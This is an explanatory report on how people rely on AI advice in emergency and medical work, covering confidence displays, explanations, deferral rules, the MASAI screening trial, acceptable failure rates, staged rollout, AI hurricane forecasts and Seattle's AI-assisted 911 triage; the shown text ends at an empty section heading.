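Showing a confidence score beside each cardiac-arrest alert lets a dispatcher act at once when the score is 90 per cent and ask another question when it is 20 per cent. This helps only if the model is calibrated, so that about seven in ten patients whose calls score 70 per cent are in cardiac arrest. If the model is overconfident, perhaps only four in ten will be, and a dispatcher who believes the score will send too many ambulances. Ten calls are too few to judge calibration, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, five or fewer of ten calls scored at 70 per cent would be arrests about 15 per cent of the time.

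Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether correcting a model's probabilities changes people's decisions. They reduced the average error in a model's rain forecasts from about 9 percentage points to under 1. In an online experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers, with a model corrected in the same way. The correction made no significant difference to how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed it.

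Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive them. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A stated probability *p* feels like

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, a stated 90 per cent feels like about 79 per cent and a stated 10 per cent feels like about 17 per cent. The researchers reversed the formula, displaying a 79 per cent chance as roughly 90 per cent. People's decisions then followed the model significantly more closely than when it was only calibrated.

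The experiments did not measure whether closer agreement improved decisions. Calibration leaves the order of the predictions mostly unchanged, so a correlation between predictions and decisions may not reflect much of what calibration improves. An exaggerated probability would also mislead anyone who compared it with an action threshold. If an agency told dispatchers to send a full response above 85 per cent, those using the adjusted display would send one when the true probability was well below that.

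Earlier experiments also give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence improved trust calibration but not decisions. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which displayed confidence affected trust much less than the model's stated or observed accuracy. In another 2022 study, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people made more accurate final decisions when a model's confidence was overstated. Overstated confidence may help because people give good advice too little weight, as participants in the dot experiments did, but it would also make wrong answers more persuasive.

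Reading a probability takes about a second, but weighing it against a caller's description takes longer. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that emergency clinicians may find such information hard to use when they are overloaded. An agency could decide beforehand how to respond to each level of probability and show an instruction instead, such as "ask again about breathing" for a moderate probability or "send a full response" for a high one.

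### Explaining the advice

An explanation might show which of the caller's words set off an alert, or which part of an X-ray most influenced a diagnosis. If the Copenhagen alert had displayed the phrase that triggered it, a dispatcher could have noticed when the software misheard the caller. Hildt cites an analysis by Amann and colleagues suggesting that explanations would have increased the dispatchers' compliance, though this would help only if they complied mostly with correct alerts.

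Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on reviews and law-school admission questions, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the AI's answers and confidence improved people's performance, and adding explanations did not improve it further.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw only the model's diagnosis, while others also saw a heat map of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced it. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing heart failure in heavier patients.

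| Change in accuracy from 73% without AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians, but clinicians who saw them did not recover significantly more of the lost accuracy than those who saw only the diagnosis. Any effect of heat maps on people who use a standard model is also small, and the ranges of uncertainty for the accuracy gains with and without them overlap widely.

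An explanation can also misrepresent the model. Hildt describes an attempt to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with three neural networks. A separate program estimated which brain regions had influenced each network's diagnosis. Because that program only approximates the networks, a doctor may be convinced by a region it highlights even though the network based its diagnosis on something else.

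A dispatcher could read two or three highlighted words during a call, but not a paragraph of reasoning. A short explanation would be most useful for spotting an obvious error, such as a misheard word. It would be less useful when the error came from a caller's misleading description, because the highlighted words would match what the caller said and seem to support the alert.

### Asking for a judgement first

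People who reach their own answer first can compare it with the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked, so a service that adopted one might have to prevent its staff from bypassing it.

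In medical diagnosis, it may matter less whether people give their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, those who gave their own first averaged 82 per cent, and those with only conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. In both orders, the AI also compared its opinion with the clinician's and listed where they disagreed. This may have provided some of the benefit that deciding first has in other settings.

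People also reject more of an AI's errors when they have longer to consider its advice. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues suggest giving people more time when the AI is less confident, but people would then have the least time to catch errors the AI was confident about.

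If a patient in cardiac arrest loses 10 per cent of his chance of survival each minute, fifteen extra seconds would reduce that chance by about 2.5 per cent. Requiring dispatchers to record a judgement before seeing an alert would also remove most of the model's 20-second lead on arrests that both would recognise. The remaining benefit would be a second chance for dispatchers to recognise arrests they were about to miss.

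*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a warning used in routine work at German breast-screening centres. It appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan normal, and only if the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The warning appeared for about 4,000 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 20 warnings. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison between scans read with and without it is open to bias. The 204 diagnoses are more direct evidence of the warning's effect, although another radiologist would have given some of those scans a second look anyway.

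This is close to the accuracy of the Copenhagen model, whose alerts were right about 3 per cent of the time when they contradicted the dispatcher. The German warnings were still useful because a radiologist can look at a scan again in a minute or so without harming anyone. Similarly, a dispatcher could ask one more question about breathing, which would take far fewer resources than sending a full response to every such call.

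### Training on the model's failures

Training happens before an emergency, so it takes no time during one. In a laboratory simulation of a process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the failures checked its later advice more thoroughly. This training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, as some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one.

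Describing a model's weaknesses can also help people match their trust to its accuracy. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants received one of five introductions to the AI. Only the one explaining that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer reliably affected how well participants' trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The cases participants then saw still explained much more of the variation between participants than any introduction did.

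Telling people promptly whether they were right may not be enough to teach them how confident to be. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which feedback on outcomes failed to do this. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. On the first 100 images, which came with immediate feedback, nearly half of their answers were within ten percentage points of complete certainty, although they were right only about 69 per cent of the time.

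The novices then practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its answers. In a final test without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 on a scale where 0 is perfect. That group improved no more than the others at telling the cells apart. They had apparently learnt to be less certain in general, which would help a dispatcher who is too quick to overrule an alert but not one who already hesitates.

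An emergency service could use recorded calls to give dispatchers far more practice than real work does. In an afternoon, a Copenhagen dispatcher could work through as many alerts as she saw in the whole trial, saying after each one what she would do and then learning the diagnosis. The service should include calls the model missed and the kinds of call it handles badly, such as those with heavy dialects. It should also keep the true proportion of false alerts, or at least tell her what it is, because practising mostly on the model's failures would teach her to ignore a useful system.

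### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. Participants forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. About a third chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Nearly as many chose it when the limit was two percentiles, so people seem to want some control rather than a lot. Those who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it and the limits restricted how much worse they could make its answers.

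A dispatcher cannot make a small adjustment to a prediction of cardiac arrest, as she could to a number. She could instead choose between a full response and a single ambulance, or the service could let its dispatchers set the threshold for alerts within limits. Setting the threshold beforehand would take no time during a call. But the Copenhagen dispatchers had helped to design their alert and still hardly changed what they did, so giving people some control over a system does not guarantee that they will use it. Letting people adjust a model also addresses only underreliance, because someone who trusts the model too much will leave its errors uncorrected.

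### Dividing cases between people and the model

All the methods so far leave a person to decide, case by case, whether to follow the model. An organisation can instead make that choice in advance with a *deferral rule*: let the model decide only where its expected error is lower than the human's. If *s* is the model's score for a case, the model decides when

error of model at *s* < error of human at *s*.

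Both errors are measured on past cases with known outcomes. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, each miss counts for more. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 invented cases, with misses and false alarms counted equally.

| Model's score | Cases | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 10%** | 800 | 8 | 16 | Model |
| **10% to 70%** | 150 | 45 | 20 | Doctor |
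| **Above 70%** | 50 | 5 | 9 | Model |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 58 | 45 | 33 errors under the rule |

Although the model makes more errors than the doctor overall, the two together make fewer than either alone. Most of the experiments on combining people and AI failed to get this result because participants had to judge for themselves when the model was better.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a model's diagnosis and when to defer to a clinician. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, and never examines the scans. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than two radiologists with an arbitrator, while missing no more cancers.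 It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of the five commercial models tested.

Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped to develop CoDoC, describes the setting as hypothetical. The evaluation used old records, so it affected no patient's diagnosis and could not show how clinicians would behave if a machine took the easier cases. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans might become slower, more tired or more skilled. CoDoC's rule for assigning cases can also go out of date. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model's errors double, CoDoC will keep sending the model the same kinds of cases until someone checks the results.

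The MASAI trial in Sweden tested, with real patients, a related way of dividing the work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans went to a single radiologist.

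*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

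| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI would keep any increase in interval cancers below 20 per cent. The result met that limit, with a plausible range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than this result supports, because the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance.

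The rise in sensitivity is significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 per 1,000 at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Some of those extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many. MASAI does not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the AI's marks may have helped the radiologists find cancers. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial is not evidence for letting a model decide alone.

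This approach suits screening because a scan can wait while software assigns it to a reader. In a dispatch centre, a dispatcher is already on the line, so handing the decision to the model would save her little work. In Copenhagen, the rule would also have left the decision to dispatchers for most alerts that contradicted them, because the dispatchers were usually right.

MASAI's arrangement would transfer better to emergency calls, with the model choosing which calls get a second listener. The Copenhagen model flagged only about 12 calls a day across the whole service. An experienced colleague could have joined each of those calls while the first dispatcher kept talking. The trial did not test this, and the colleague would have to pick up the conversation within seconds.

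### Matching a model to a trusted expert

Sometimes nobody can say which decision was right, even afterwards. After a bombing, for example, medics may have more casualties than they can treat, and experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. In such cases, responders cannot use a model's record of accuracy to decide whether to rely on it. DARPA, the American military research agency, set up its In the Moment programme to study an alternative, in which a model makes the choices a trusted human expert would make.

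Researchers describe an expert by attributes, such as how much weight she gives to fairness or how willing she is to take risks, and instruct a language model to decide the same way. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) created 62 triage scenarios covering six of these attributes and showed that instructions alone could shift several models' choices towards a chosen profile. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) built software for comparing ways of doing this and tested these methods on triage decisions and opinion surveys.

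Both studies measured how well a model's choices matched a profile, not whether medics relied on it appropriately. The reasoning behind the programme is plausible, since people object to machines most when a decision is moral. But a model whose priorities match a medic's can still be wrong about how badly someone is bleeding, and a medic who trusts it because its priorities seem to match hers may be slower to notice the error. Matching an expert's values would not help with a factual question, such as whether a patient's heart has stopped.

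A medic would see only a recommendation, which takes little time to read. The service would have to work out and agree on which expert's judgement to copy before the emergency, because that takes longer.

### What ambulance crews ask for

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*. Nineteen worried about the accuracy of AI, including its tendency to invent things. Fifteen thought it would add to their mental load or distract them, and 11 feared losing professional control. Nine mentioned overreliance and fading skills, particularly among newer staff, and nine asked who would be liable if the AI was wrong. Four said that using it could take too long, especially if they had to check its answers against another source.

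These concerns count against methods that give crews more to read. Hou and colleagues found that crews already have to use their eyes and hands for nearly every device, and they also need them for the patient. The radio is useful throughout a call partly because crews don't have to keep looking at it. A spoken prompt would also leave their eyes free, but it would compete with the patient, the radio and the crew's own voices.

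The crews mostly wanted help with remembering, recording and calculating. They suggested tools that transcribe speech, log the time of each treatment, keep track of the steps in a protocol, calculate doses and draft reports. Some also wanted help interpreting heart traces or reaching a diagnosis. A crew member can quickly check a dose or a missed step, but she has the same problem as the dispatcher when a diagnosis contradicts her own, because she can't quickly check which is right. The interviewers had asked the crews to imagine an AI that was always right, so their answers show which tools would be useful but not how accurate those tools would have to be.

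Seven clinicians also worried about reliability, particularly where the signal is poor. One predicted that if a device lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". These clinicians had rarely used AI during a call, and they might behave differently once they had a device to use. But an ambulance service has to deal with such objections before the subtler methods can help.

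### Which methods have the best evidence

None of the tests described here took place during live emergency work. The ranking below is therefore based on the strength of the evidence of benefit and how closely the test conditions resemble those of an emergency service. Explanations rank low despite the large test with hospital clinicians, because that test did not clearly show that they protect against wrong advice.

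| Method | Best evidence of benefit | Time it takes during an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Dividing cases** | Randomised trial in routine breast screening | None for the first responder, if a colleague does the extra check |
| **2. Judgement before advice** | Cancers found in routine German screening; experiments with volunteers | Delays the advice until the person has decided |
| **3. Training on failures** | Small laboratory experiment; online studies | None |
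| **4. Displayed confidence** | Online experiments with mixed results | A second to read, longer to weigh |
| **5. Adjustable output** | Forecasting experiments, without emergencies | None if staff choose the settings beforehand |
| **6. Explanations** | Small gains for clinicians using a sound model | A second or two for a few words |
| **7. Matching a trusted expert** | Simulated decisions, without responders | Little, after long preparation |

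## How much failure should be accepted, and who decides

No training or display will remove every error, so a service has to accept that errors will harm some patients, whether it adopts a model or relies on people alone. A model can leave patients worse off even if it makes fewer errors in a test than the staff who do the job now, which is a commonly proposed standard for adopting one.

### The argument from fewer errors

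The full argument has five steps.

1. In tests, the model makes fewer errors than people.
2. This advantage holds in the field.
3. The model's errors cost no more than human errors.
4. They do not strike many people at once.
5. Someone answers for them.

If all five are true, a service that rejects the model lets patients die to avoid a kind of error it finds more disturbing. Most of the disagreement is about the last four.

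A model can keep its advantage in live work, but not all do. Copenhagen's model was about as accurate on live calls as on recordings. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in live use, missing two-thirds of septic patients in Michigan after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. Even a model that stays accurate may not improve the service. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised barely more cardiac arrests when they could see the model's alerts. As well as testing the model itself, a service therefore needs to compare staff who have it with staff who don't.

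A good reason to count human and machine errors equally is that a patient whose cardiac arrest goes unrecognised is just as badly off whether a person or a model missed it. But a simple count treats misses and false alarms alike. The Copenhagen model missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers but raised many more false alarms, so whether it did better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

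The model's errors may also fall on different people than the dispatchers' errors do. The model missed 15 per cent of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers missed 22.5 per cent. If one caller in 20 spoke a heavy dialect, the model could miss half of the arrests on those calls and about 13 per cent of the others, and still miss 15 per cent overall. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would accept that, but someone who thinks an emergency service owes every caller a similar chance would not. The two could agree if the service left the heavy-dialect calls to its dispatchers.

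Human errors are usually scattered across dispatchers, while a faulty software update affects every desk at once. If dispatchers miss 10% of cardiac arrests on any given day, and a model misses none on 19 days out of 20 but all of them on the twentieth, the model misses half as many overall. In a city with two or three arrests a day, the model would still be the better choice, because even its worst day would cause few deaths.

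If a flood model fails to warn an entire valley rather than a few households, the harm grows faster than the number of errors, because crews and hospitals can't help thousands of households at once. The same concern applies to software that many services share, such as Epic's sepsis model. But engineers can find a shared error more easily and correct it everywhere overnight, which is faster than a service can retrain all its dispatchers.

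Someone must be accountable for a model's errors, even if the model saves lives, because its accuracy can fall. That person needs the information to notice the decline and the authority to switch the model off. Dispatchers usually lack both, even though they tend to get the blame for errors in tasks they share with machines.

### What waiting costs

Requiring self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers would delay their introduction. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, the earlier introduction nearly always saved more lives, and over about 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

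The scenarios differed in how quickly the cars would spread and improve, how much people would drive, and how safe human drivers would become. In these scenarios, the cars also kept improving once they were on the road, partly because of the experience gained there. Introducing slightly safer cars early therefore saves some lives immediately and leads to much safer cars sooner.

A public backlash could reverse the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year switches to self-driving cars at once. Cars that were 10 per cent safer would save 4,000 lives a year, or 40,000 during a ten-year wait for cars that were 90 per cent safer. But if early crashes turned people against the technology and delayed the safer cars by three years, 108,000 more people would die. Early introduction would then save more lives on average only if the chance of such a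 backlash were below about 37 per cent. That threshold would be higher if the early cars improved during the ten years.

Kalra and Groves' reasoning only partly applies to emergency alerts. The Copenhagen researchers did not retrain the model for their trial, so the live calls did not improve it. Use improves a model only if the service collects outcomes and pays for retraining. A more accurate alert also helps only if a dispatcher acts on it, whereas a safer car protects its passengers as soon as they ride in it.

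### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

A rule that allows a model once it reaches a certain level of safety is useful only if someone can tell when it has. Suppose a model has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

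(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model with no failures in 100 cases could still fail 3 per cent of the time. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Dividing 3 by the number of cases, when none has failed, gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a service needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, and more if any failures occur.

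| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

A model's failure rate can be measured only on cases where that failure was possible. Copenhagen's model processed 169,049 calls during the trial period, but only 1,110 of them involved a cardiac arrest it could have missed. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to show that even a perfect model missed fewer than one arrest in 1,000, and about four months to show that it missed fewer than one in 100. Showing the latter for the one caller in 20 with a heavy dialect would take about seven years.

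Self-driving cars have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

To show that a model makes fewer errors than people, a service has to estimate both error rates, which takes more cases when errors are rare. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 420 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between missing 22.5 per cent of them and missing 15 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a drop in an error rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, it would need about 23,500 cases in each group. It is therefore hard to show that a model is better than staff who make few errors, even if the model makes half as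 many.

The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A clean record from summer is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a winter influenza wave, and one software version's record doesn't strictly apply to the next.

Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers argue mainly from the design, for example by showing that several independent parts would all have to fail together. Nobody can yet derive a failure rate from a neural network's internal workings in this way, so emergency services have to depend more on records of performance.

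### From silent testing to full use

A service can build this record without exposing many patients to an unproven model if it introduces the model in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the service can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent testing** | The model runs on live cases, but staff do not see its output | Local accuracy, number of alerts, technical faults | How staff will respond |
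| **Limited use** | Some staff see the output, or staff see it for some kinds of case | Effects on decisions, delays and workload | Failures too rare to appear yet |
| **Full use** | All staff see the output | Rare failures and changes in accuracy | What would have happened without the model |

Silent testing can show how often alerts will be wrong at a particular site far faster than staff could learn it. In Copenhagen, a month of silent testing would have produced more than 300 alerts, enough to estimate the share that were real to within about four percentage points. It would also have revealed that the servers were too small, which the researchers instead discovered during the trial.

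An ethical objection to hiding alerts from dispatchers is that the model may detect a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher misses, and nobody intervenes. Delaying the use of alerts is easier to justify while it is uncertain whether they do more good than harm. A service can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand how many cases it needs to evaluate them.

During limited use, the service should compare similar cases with and without the model, ideally assigned at random. This is the only stage at which it can easily find out whether accurate alerts change decisions. If it skips the comparison and gives every dispatcher the model at once, it won't be able to tell whether an improvement came from the model, new staff or better training. Hiding a small share of alerts during full use would allow the comparison to continue, but would put the patients in those cases at some disadvantage.

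Withdrawal criteria are rules that the service sets in advance for suspending the model. Suppose the service expects a model to miss 15 per cent of cardiac arrests and checks about 70 arrests a month. If it suspended the model after any month with 17 or more misses, a model that was performing as expected would be suspended by chance about once in three years. If the miss rate doubled to 30 per cent, the rule would catch the change in the first month nearly nine times out of ten. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more needless suspensions, which are harmful if staff have got used to working with the model.

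Such a rule works only if the service finds out about misses. Copenhagen could match its calls to a national registry of cardiac arrests. A service without such a registry might record thousands of calls and still not know which patients the model missed.

### Hurricane forecasts and published errors

Forecasters learn within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's *track*, the path of its centre, and its *intensity*, the speed of its strongest winds. Every year it checks the accuracy of those forecasts and of the models behind them (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*). It measures the errors as distances and wind speeds, so outsiders can check them too.

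Google DeepMind's model entered this system in stages. Traditional models calculate a storm's movement from the physics of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's learns patterns from past weather. Norcross reports in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026) that Google let forecasters run the model on past storms before the 2025 season, and that it did well enough for the center to consider it alongside other models. The center's science officer told the National Weather Service that testing came before any use in operational decisions. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that forecasters began using AI models operationally in late June 2025, and that in 2026 the center added DeepMind's to some of the blends of models it bases its forecasts on.

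The model's most famous success came in October 2025. About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, when it was still a Category 1 storm, the center forecast that it would reach Category 5, the strongest category. The center made this forecast largely because of DeepMind's projections. Its science officer nonetheless told Freedman (2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*) that performance over a season matters more than performance in one storm, and a DeepMind representative gave a similar warning.

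The season's results were good for track and mixed for intensity.

| | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Official forecasts, Atlantic, 2025** | Errors below the five-year average at every range | Errors above the five-year average |
| **DeepMind, 2025** | Slightly better than the official forecast at short range | Lowest errors of any model over the season |
| **European Centre's AI model, 2025** | Better than the Centre's physics-based model | No skill |
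| **DeepMind, 2026 to 6 September** | Lower errors than the official forecast and all other public models | No season-wide figure published |

The results for the official forecasts and the short-range comparison with DeepMind come from the National Hurricane Center's report, which attributes the intensity errors mainly to storms that strengthened rapidly. James Franklin, a former head of one of the center's branches, calculated both the intensity ranking that Freedman reports and the 2026 track results in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The European results come from Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A model has "no skill" if it does no better than a simple baseline.

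A service should verify each task separately. A forecaster who had seen only the track forecasts from the European Centre's model, for example, might have wrongly trusted its intensity forecasts as well. DeepMind's intensity errors were the lowest that season, but they were not necessarily small, because everyone found intensity hard to forecast.

The size of DeepMind's advantage depends on the comparison. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, gives preliminary figures for 13 storms from the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy. Five days ahead, DeepMind's forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 300 kilometres), while the main American physics-based model missed by 360. But forecasters already had better guidance than that model, and according to the official report, DeepMind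 was only slightly more accurate than the center's own forecasts at short range. DeepMind's average five-day error is also nearly the distance from New Orleans to Destin, Florida.

When Hurricane Isaias formed in 2026, forecasters had to choose between two possible landfalls. Physics-based models initially predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana and mostly forecast a weaker storm, while DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the Florida Panhandle. The National Hurricane Center followed DeepMind's model closely and forecast a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias came ashore near Destin in early October as a Category 2 storm, KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports.

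The center's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that AI models had been more consistent from one run to the next and had already proved fairly reliable. Forecasters could rely on the model without understanding how it produced its forecasts. McNoldy told KJZZ that not knowing why it was right made meteorologists uncomfortable, but a published record of its errors gave them another basis for trust.

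That record is still short. Each storm produces many forecasts, but they share the same weather, so 13 storms are closer to 13 independent tests than to hundreds. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, and much of that year's evidence comes from the Pacific. A model that learns from past storms might also fail on an unusual one. The center guards against this by blending models, since an individual model's projections can change drastically between runs. Its operations chief told The Straits Times that the AI models were trained on a baseline from physics-based models, so the two types may share some errors.

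Hurricane forecasters have days to compare models and revise a forecast. The evidence from their work supports publishing a model's errors for each task, but it does not show that a dispatcher with a few seconds to decide would rely on a model as well as forecasters do.

### Seattle's live prompts

Seattle introduced a model on emergency calls with much less public evidence. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the city's fire department began using live prompts from Corti, the company behind Copenhagen's model, in December 2023. The software monitors all 911 medical calls. When a call seems suitable for a nurse, it suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away.

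The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the software only to check completed calls. Dispatchers still decide whether to transfer a caller, and the department does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt. But it did not tell callers about the software or hold a public review, and it published no results before extending its use to live calls.

In a Corti press release (2024), the department's medical director credited the company's technology with increasing referrals to nurse lines by over 50 per cent, but a department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was 32 per cent. Neither figure is evidence that the extra transfers were right. Other changes could also have caused part of the increase, and nobody has published a comparison with similar calls handled without prompts.

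The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they had not. He still considered the system validated and said the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. Under staged testing, the failure to meet that aim and the unmeasured effect on patients are reasons to wait before expanding.

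A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need it, while a wrong prompt in Seattle could delay one for someone who did. If wrongly diverting a caller does 99 times as much harm as needlessly sending an ambulance, a dispatcher should divert a caller only when she is at least 99 per cent sure that the nurse line is enough. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 diverted callers had urgently needed an ambulance, Seattle would have to follow about 3,000 of them and find none who did.

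Seattle does not collect some of the most basic information needed to decide how much failure to accept. When the nurse line opened in 2022, the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the line's nurses from the usual time standards and stopped tracking when they arrived. That year, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after her transfer and was later found dead. Her death shows how badly a transfer can go, but it is not evidence against the prompts, which began more than a year later. The city can't say how often callers have had similar waits since.

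A city technology officer warned the department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls posed risks to equity. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to inform the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), but the department apparently did little about them. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned bias related to accent, disability and race. The warning was reasonable. Copenhagen's model had more trouble with heavy dialects, and Seattle's fire chief says the software responds to a caller's pace and tone as well as to the words. A stroke or a speech impairment can alter pace and tone. It is not known whether the prompts treat these callers worse.

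City council members questioned fire officials in September 2026. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the chair of the public safety committee wants the city to track ambulances ordered by nurses and consider time standards for them. The ambulance company would have to agree to any change to its current contract. Fire officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the prompts but did not immediately give details. By November, experts were calling for the fire department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation was complete.

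The Seattle Fire Department has since publicly reviewed a different Corti product in its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). This product transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software, patients may refuse it, and crew members check every transcript. A transcription error in a medical record can do serious harm, but a crew member has several chances to correct it. The prompts, which can influence whether an ambulance comes at once, received no comparable public review before they went live.

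### A narrower task in New Orleans

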